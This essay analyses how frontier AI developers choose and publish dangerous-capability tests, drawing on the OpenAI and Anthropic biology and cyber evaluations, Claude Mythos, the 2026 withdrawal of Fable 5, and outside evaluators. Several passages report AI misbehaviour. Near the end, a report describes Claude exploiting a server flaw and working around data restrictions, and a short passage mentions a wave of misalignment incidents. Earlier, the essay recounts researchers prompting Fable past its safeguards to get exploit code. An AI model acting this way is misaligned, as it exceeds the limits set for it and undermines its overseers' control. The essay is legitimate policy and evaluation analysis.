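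OpenAI made a similar decision in July for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer on its own. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the agent High in biology and chemistry but states that OpenAI has no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. The agent answered four of ten very hard biology questions selected by SecureBio, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with it. They thought it could greatly help people with laboratory experience, but it also gave wrong details that could set a semi-skilled attacker back by months. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier models.

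OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already very close to a High rating and that several small improvements could add up to a dangerous one. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who believed that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI also rated GPT-5 High, again without definitive evidence.

The approach spread to cybersecurity in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes the company's first general-purpose model with protections for High cyber capability.

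### What a sharper test is worth once safeguards exist

Suppose the developer values a release without extra safeguards at 1 and a release with them at 0.95. The decision-maker accepts a release with the safeguards even if the model is certainly dangerous, but accepts one without them only if the probability of danger is at most 0.1. The prior probability of danger is 0.5.

| | No test | Perfect test | Developer's best test |
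|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards available | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| No safeguards available | 0 | 0.5 | 0.556 |

The developer's best test is the usual one-sided test, which here passes 56% of models. Without safeguards, the developer has a good chance of deploying if it runs this test and no chance if it doesn't. With safeguards, a pass only saves the developer the cost of using them, so the test adds less than 0.03 to its expected payoff. A delay that reduced the value of deployment by 3% would make the test not worth running.

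Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate models that monitor requests and answers and block those related to biological weapons. The classifiers need extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate users. Anthropic said that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the ASL-3 protections if the model turned out not to need them. Once the protections were in place, a result confirming that the model needed them would not have changed the terms of release, while a result showing that it didn't could have saved some money.

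OpenAI had no such middle option for gpt-oss, since anyone could remove its refusals. It went much further in training gpt-oss to be dangerous than it reported doing for ChatGPT agent a few weeks earlier. Because one company made both decisions under the same framework, the contrast is better evidence for the theory than a comparison between companies would be. It still doesn't show OpenAI's motive, because a developer that cared only about preventing harm would also have less need for a strong test once it had good safeguards.

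Tests are still useful for checking whether a model has reached the next level of danger, where the existing safeguards would no longer be enough. Anthropic had to rule out the need for a stricter standard, ASL-4, before it could release Opus 4. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, which covers an updated version of the model, puts its main biology tests under the heading "ASL-4 rule-out evaluations" and lists some automated ASL-3 tests as additional. OpenAI had experts check whether ChatGPT agent could help design new biological threats, and they rated none of its attempts "Critical", the level above High.

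A precautionary rating can also earn a company some credit. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for rating the agent High without definitive evidence of risk. But companies can't count on such credit. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was more hostile to Anthropic's launch.

Developers can also redefine what counts as dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons. An update may make a threshold stricter, looser or just clearer. The persuasion models leave this choice out because they fix the definition of danger before the developer picks a test.

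### Closer outside testing after the 2026 incidents

By September 2026 outsiders had new reasons for doubt. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) refers to a recent wave of misalignment incidents, after which OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. One incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Cotra worked on the investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

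Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the usual kind of outside test could not have caught this incident. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release, and the Hugging Face problem arose much earlier in development. (Apollo has been preparing to work inside companies as an evaluator, so it has a stake in the argument.)

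The theory predicts that developers facing more doubt will want more informative tests, and both companies moved in that direction. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks OpenAI picked credible partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

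Both had also made commitments under the White House accord, so doubt was not the only pressure on them. These evaluators also look at more than capability. Apollo points out that the risk of losing control of a model depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model itself, so a METR report is only partly a test in the sense used here.

Access also doesn't guarantee useful findings, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Anthropic cannot publish some information because it is commercially sensitive or could help attackers, so it wants evaluators to check that information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible, partly to deter companies from hiring overly friendly ones. In Lerner and Tirole's model, companies avoid such evaluators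 anyway, because their endorsements persuade nobody. But that requires outsiders to know how friendly an evaluator is, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports open questions about the independence of the whole field.

### What reviews of evaluations have found

An outside test can affect deployment only if somebody acts on a bad result. Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public signs that anyone had done so in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, from November 2026. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings. Of these, 211 were bad news about an identifiable model or developer and described a possible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

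They classed 179 findings as significant risks. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% probably overstates how often companies did nothing, because a company that fixed a problem quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, counts as not having responded. Even so, if outside findings rarely delay a release, outside tests are mostly harmless in the theory's sense, and a developer has little reason to resist them. The number of outside evaluations of a model is therefore weak evidence of how much its developer was willing to risk.

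*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which also makes many of their tests weak. Outsiders know even less about tests inside companies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, much of what developers know about their models' performance on internal evaluations remains undisclosed. Cotra argues that companies' public claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to prove or disprove. This is the judgement of someone who works in the field, and it isn't based on a sample of claims.

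Ezell and Bucknall's *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe how companies control evidence about their own products. A company can influence which research gets done, restrict who sees the results, affect how much people trust them, or avoid acknowledging a risk. Bayesian persuasion mainly concerns the first method. The parallel makes strategic testing by AI developers more plausible, but doesn't establish how common it is.

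Developers say that good tests are hard to build. Anthropic's November guide, *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model did better on a set of evaluations someone built. The guide defines safety evaluations as tests of a model's propensity to cause harm, rather than its capabilities. A model can therefore become safer in this sense while its dangerous capabilities grow, so a decision-maker would be wrong to read the claim as evidence about capability.

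### Other explanations for weak tests

A developer might run a weak test to save money or to meet a launch date. The science may also be too young to offer anything better, or newer models may have outgrown the test. These explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Cost | Expensive tests are small or missing, while cheap ones are thorough |
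| Haste | Tests get better when the launch date slips |
| Immature methods | Evaluators with no stake in the release do no better, and errors fall on both sides |
| Outgrown test | Most new models score near the maximum, and the developer replaces the test |
| Strategy | Tests are harmless when approval looks certain and sharper when it is in doubt |

Human trials are the clearest case where the expense or effort of a test might matter. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a human trial only for Anthropic. A trial like Anthropic's costs little compared with developing a frontier model, so money alone probably doesn't explain the difference. But asking people to plan a biological attack also takes time and requires careful handling of what they write, which might deter a company.

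The tests of ChatGPT agent show signs of haste. The product apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. It began to answer after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches, and its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's. OpenAI published this, which a company trying to hide the agent's abilities would be unlikely to do.

Immature methods clearly explain some of the weakness. Batalis (2026) notes in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that finding errors added to a published protocol is not direct evidence that a model can help with a failed experiment. OpenAI used this kind of test for both gpt-oss and ChatGPT agent. Other mistakes make a model look more dangerous than it is. For example, a model that can search the web may find the answers to a test there, and OpenAI lowered its reported score for o3 after removing more such cases.

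ChatGPT agent scored close to 100% in every category of OpenAI's older test of whether models produce disallowed content, so the test could no longer distinguish a good model from a slightly better one. A company that only wanted to look safe would have kept the easy test, but OpenAI added a harder one and planned to stop publishing results from the old one. On the harder test, the agent scored as low as 80% in one category.

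A capability test on which every new model gets the maximum score flags them all as dangerous, so it can't help a developer win approval, but a harder version can. OpenAI replaced its capture-the-flag challenges with a harder set, on which models score roughly 30 to 50% lower. If the threshold for danger stayed the same, a dangerous model would be more likely to score below it and be judged safe. OpenAI reran o3 and another older model on the new set, which at least lets readers compare models.

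Cost and haste are harder to separate from strategy, because half-hearted testing usually makes a model look less capable than it is, which is also what a developer seeking approval would want. It would help to compare how a company tests the same skill for different purposes. If it gives a model many attempts and good tools on a coding benchmark that it advertises, but one attempt and no tools on a hacking test, neither immature science nor lack of money explains the difference well. It would also help to see whether a company accepts a stronger test from a competent outsider when the test is free and causes no delay. Refusing wouldn't save money or time, although the company might be worried about confidentiality.

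A developer would help outsiders most by publishing, before it runs a test, the score that would stop a release. OpenAI reports how human experts did on many of its biology tests, but a model can outscore the experts without receiving a High rating. On the virology questions, every model in the comparison scored above the human average of 40%, including GPT-4o, which was much older than ChatGPT agent. Outsiders cannot tell from these scores which result would have stopped a release, or whether any would have.

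## Tests published to show that a model is powerful

In theory, a developer that gains from looking capable wants a test that identifies every capable model, even if it sometimes labels a weak one as capable. Few real cases can be compared with this prediction. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, counts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether.

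### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model wrote unusually fluent text for its time, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news or spam. The company released a small version immediately, larger ones over the following months, and the full model in November.

OpenAI showed what GPT-2 could do by publishing samples of its writing. These were good evidence of capability but weak evidence of danger, because nobody knew how much harm fluent text would do. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's delay in releasing the model as a general precaution by a company that did not know what it had built. The model turned out to be harmless, but OpenAI's warning had drawn attention to it. InfoQ (2026) reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos seven years later, Reddit users brought up GPT-2 and asked whether the alarm was hype or marketing.

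### What Anthropic tested and published

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, mainly because the model was skilled at finding zero-days (previously unknown software flaws) and writing exploits (code that uses a flaw to attack a system). According to a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, so no test result prevented a general release under that policy. Anthropic also concluded that catastrophic risks remained low.

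The first two results in the table come from the system card. The other two come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, which Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic.

| Test | Mythos Preview | Earlier Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|
| 35 capture-the-flag challenges, ten attempts each | Solved every challenge every time | Already close to the maximum |
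| 1,507 known flaws in real software (CyberGym), one attempt each | 83% | 67% for Opus 4.6 |
| Writing exploits for known flaws in the Firefox browser | 181 working exploits | 2 in several hundred attempts by Opus 4.6 |
| About 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, one run each | Took full control of 10 programs | Never took full control |

Carlini and colleagues also searched for zero-days. They put the model in an isolated container with a program's source code and asked it to find a security flaw. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain flaws, and another copy checked the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost under $20,000 and revealed a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Anthropic engineers with no formal security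 training asked the model for a way to take over a computer remotely and had a working exploit the next morning.

This testing is much stronger than a developer would need just to satisfy a rule, which fits the prediction that developers choose sharp tests when capability helps sell the model. The comparison with biology fits less well. Anthropic ran its cyber benchmarks at default effort with extended thinking switched off, although the model had a tool for reasoning between steps. It switched extended thinking on for most of its biology tests, and for the automated ones it reported the highest score from several versions of the model. A company that cared only about impressive hacking scores would have done the opposite. Still, the cyber results are easier to interpret because they include exact counts and costs, while Anthropic could say only that it was hard to be confident whether the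 model passed its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. This difference can be explained without reference to incentives, since testers can check directly whether a program crashes but can't test a biological weapon that way.

Anthropic also published tests that the model failed. The model could not turn a flaw in virtual-machine software into a working exploit. In tests by outside groups, it could not complete a simulated attack on industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox (a closed environment that limits what a program can reach).

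Most of the zero-day findings were impossible to check in April. Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details, and Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some claims difficult to verify. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the withheld findings and promised to release the documents within 135 days of reporting each flaw. The fingerprints would expose any later change to those findings, but they don't show how many other reports turned out to be wrong.

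### What independent testers measured

The UK government's AI Security Institute published its own test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a person an estimated 20 hours.

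On average, Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. That looks like a moderate improvement, but the number of completed attacks in the same runs looks like a breakthrough. For example, if a model had the same chance of getting through each step, raising that chance from 90% to 96% would raise its chance of completing all 32 from about 3% to about 27%. The institute published both measures, but a developer would report completed attacks if it wanted to look capable and steps if it wanted to look safe.

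The simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system. Mythos failed a second simulation, called Cooling Tower, but a month later a newer version solved it in three of ten attempts and the first simulation in six of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

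Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of three to thirteen months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had shown the two models as equal, partly because testers had used a weaker early version of Mythos and because both models scored near the maximum. The first public evidence therefore understated the exploit-writing ability of the model that Anthropic's partners had received.

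Epoch AI was much less sure about finding flaws. Public records of serious flaws at 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But spending on the search had also jumped, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

### The charge of marketing

Small (2026) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which usually means getting rules written to suit an established company. The security researcher Bruce Schneier expressed a similar view in an interview, summed up by the title of Schneier's *Claude Mythos Is Mostly “Marketing Hype”*. Others found the danger convincing, including the developer Simon Willison, who wrote *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

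The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised more specific objections in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He argued that Anthropic had tested the model with sandboxing switched off, that open-weight models could already do a fair amount of what it did, and that it was only incrementally better than recent models. "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played," he wrote.

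The first objection is right about the Firefox exploits. Anthropic's system card confirms that the test left out the browser's sandbox and other defences, so the 181 exploits would not have worked unmodified against an ordinary user. But the objection does not apply to another exploit that Carlini and colleagues describe, which chained four flaws together to escape the sandboxes of both a browser and the operating system.

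The evidence on open-weight models is harder to judge. Epoch AI cites AISLE, a security startup with a commercial interest in the answer, which reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Marcus himself notes that the open models worked in a simplified setting, and recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than finding it in a whole program.

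Newport also argues in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that progress was incremental, citing the rise in the CyberGym score from 66.6% to 83.1%. The same change can be described as roughly halving the failures. Neither description establishes how much easier an attack becomes, and the gap was larger on the exploit benchmarks, where scores were further from the maximum.

Anthropic's defenders replied that it didn't need the publicity, because it already had more demand than it could supply, and that withholding a product costs revenue. These replies weaken each other. If Anthropic was short of computing power, it could use whatever it saved by withholding Mythos to serve customers of its other models, so the restriction cost it less. (A commenter InfoQ quotes suspected that Mythos might simply be extremely expensive.) Investors can also reward capability without using any computing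 power. Anthropic raised money in May at a valuation of $965 billion and then filed for a stock market listing, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It is unclear how much of that valuation came from Mythos.

### Wrong reports about software and wrong conclusions about the model

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, criticised Anthropic for leaving out false positive rates. The flyingpenguin blog post *The Boy That Cried Mythos* similarly criticises the 244-page system card, whose cyber section gives neither a count of zero-days nor a false positive rate.

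A false positive here is a report of a software flaw that doesn't exist. This differs from a false alarm about the model's own capability, and either error can occur without the other.

Suppose a model reports 100 flaws and 80 of them are wrong. An attacker who can try them all still has 20 that might work. A defender has to check all 100, so the same error rate is a bigger problem for the defender. The missing error rate therefore matters more to the claim that Mythos is useful for defence than to the claim that it is dangerous. Even if every reported flaw were real, the long list would wrongly suggest a leap in capability if an older model could have found them all on the same budget.

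There is some evidence on false positives. Most of the flaws Carlini and colleagues discuss involve memory errors, which a standard tool can confirm automatically, and they had found no false positives in FFmpeg, a widely used video program. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one real, minor flaw and produced four false positives. According to Epoch AI, curl's maintainers nevertheless said there were not many false positives.

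The claim of thousands of serious flaws rests on a sample of 198 reports checked by professional reviewers, who agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases. Carlini and colleagues estimated that, if this agreement held for the remaining reports, Mythos had found over a thousand critical flaws and thousands more of high severity. If the sample were random, the 89% figure would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. But Anthropic sends the most serious-looking reports to reviewers first, so the sample was probably not random, and agreement may be lower for the remaining reports.

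Only some of the errors are in the direction the theory predicts. The estimate for flaw-finding may be too high, and the lack of defences made the Firefox test easier than a real attack. But the exploit-writing results have held up well, and the outside testers described their scores as a lower bound because the model kept improving when they let it run longer.

### Restricted release through Project Glasswing

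Anthropic's partner programme, Project Glasswing, started with roughly 50 organisations, including Amazon, Google and Apple, and limited them to cybersecurity work. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. For usage beyond the credits, partners paid $25 per million tokens (word fragments) the model read and $125 per million it wrote, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a commercial guide. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2, and that about 150 more organisations would join.

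Glasswing fits the prediction that a flag hurts the developer less when release is restricted. Anthropic could publish alarming results while large companies learned to use the model, and it kept at least some of the revenue. Glasswing also fits a safety motive, since defenders got time to fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

The advertising model fits badly in one respect, because it assumes that the decision-maker imposes the restriction after seeing the result. Here Anthropic chose the restriction, although its own policy would have allowed a general release and no regulator had yet intervened. A developer that cared only about money would voluntarily give up general release only if the restriction itself impressed buyers or if it expected a general release to cause trouble. Both are possible. Turning away paying customers is a more convincing sign of danger than a test score,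 because a company with a mediocre model would usually rather sell it.

The restriction lasted about two months. On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to partners and Claude Fable 5, which had the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards, to the public. *Behold Mythos!* gives Fable's prices as $10 and $50 per million tokens, well below what partners had reportedly paid for Mythos Preview. On June 2, a week before the launch, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had developed the robust safeguards that a general release would need. Anthropic later said that testers had already been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks. Perhaps the company was waiting for the last results, but readers of the June 2 statement would have thought a public release was much further off than it was.

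### The withdrawal in June

The Commerce Department's order reached Anthropic on June 12, three days after the launch. It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that the order also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the main independent testers.

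The trigger was a way around Fable's safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* traces it to Amazon researchers, who prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic answered that the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a workaround. It argued that Fable's safeguards made the model's risks comparable to those of models already on the market.

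In April Anthropic had called Mythos Preview a watershed moment for security. That claim is consistent with the later one, because it was about the underlying model and the later one was about what a user could get out of Fable. But it made it harder to persuade people of the later claim. Suppose a release is dangerous only if the model has the capability and its safeguards also fail, and the decision-maker accepts at most a 10% chance of both. If it thinks the model has a 20% chance of having the capability, it will tolerate safeguards that fail half the time, but if it is certain of the capability, it will tolerate a failure rate of only one in ten. A report of the same bypass could therefore block a model with a reputation for danger but not a less famous one.

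This fits what happened to Fable and GPT-5.5, but other explanations do too. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly to problems with the release (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic and the administration were already on bad terms. The Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, and Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. The government could also form a view of Mythos without Anthropic's publicity, because the National Security Agency had used the model to probe its own classified networks. The administration may simply have become stricter with every leading developer, since it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later.

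The government restored access to the models in stages. In late June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to over 100 US companies and federal agencies, which the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access to Fable began to return the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to security commitments from Anthropic, which promised to give federal authorities its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns.

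Anthropic also trained a new classifier to block the bypass, which made Fable refuse more harmless coding requests. When it announced the return, Anthropic said that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had tried both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the two sides' disagreement was not about the safeguards' test results.

### Did advertising danger become more expensive?

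The direct consequences for Anthropic were about two and a half weeks without its best models, some loss of convenience for users, and closer government supervision from then on. In the earlier numerical example of restricted release, a test that advertises capability was worth 1.02 and no test was worth 1. The developer flags its model one time in ten, so the test stays worthwhile as long as the developer loses less than 0.2 on average after a flag. A restricted release was worth 0.7, so a freeze that removed a tenth of that value, or 0.07, would not change the developer's choice even if it were certain to happen. A permanent ban would remove all of that value, and would change the choice if the chance of a ban after a flag were above about 29%.

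A short withdrawal shouldn't deter a developer that values publicity, but the risk of a long one might. Publicity from the order may also have offset some of the loss. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that the order strengthened Anthropic's message, because even the US government now treated its model as too dangerous. Such a warning is more persuasive from an official who has nothing to sell than from the developer.

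Anthropic's later publications give little sign that it became reluctant to publicize capability. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published before the order, was 319 pages long, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. When Anthropic announced Fable's return, it still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its current product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, lists benchmark scores beside a warning about the risks of making such models generally available. Most of the scores for Fable 5.2 come from tests with safeguards on, so they measure the product as sold.

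Anthropic has somewhat changed how it reports problems. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) is part of an effort to publish more often between system cards. It describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw on a server or worked around restrictions on data. Some cases involved government websites, and Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. The report omits the organisations' names and some details, at their request and to protect their systems. Such reports about what models tend to do are hard to read as advertisements.

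### What a sincere safety motive would predict

A developer that expects to bear enough of the harm from a dangerous model also wants the strongest test it can get. It would restrict a model it believed dangerous even if no rule required this, and it would warn people. We would therefore expect the strong tests, the partner programme and the publicity whether Anthropic wanted to show that its model was powerful or to limit the harm. Anthropic could have warned software makers privately, but the thousands of organisations outside Glasswing needed a warning too.

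The timing doesn't distinguish between the motives either. Anthropic expected other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. A cautious company would use that time to help defenders, while a commercial one would want to sell its model before rivals caught up. Releasing Fable after two months served both purposes if the safeguards were good enough.

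Tests of capabilities that customers aren't eager to buy reveal somewhat more about a developer's motives. Anthropic put considerable effort into bringing out the model's biological abilities, including trials with biology PhDs, although a strong result would mostly lead to restrictions. It also disclosed that it had found oversights late in its evaluation that put it at risk of underestimating the model. Advertising alone doesn't explain the effort or the disclosure very well. A sceptic could reply that any admission of danger makes the model seem more powerful, but then no publication could count as evidence against the claim that these tests are advertising.

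Developers that want to warn people and developers that want to impress buyers differ most over accuracy. The first have a reason to compare a new model with an old one on the same programs and budget, because defenders need to know how much has changed. The second would skip the comparison if they expected the gap to be small. Carlini and colleagues made such comparisons for Firefox exploits and for crashes in open-source programs, and the gaps were large. The thousands of zero-days produced most of the headlines, but Epoch AI still could not tell in June how much better Mythos was at finding them on a fixed budget.
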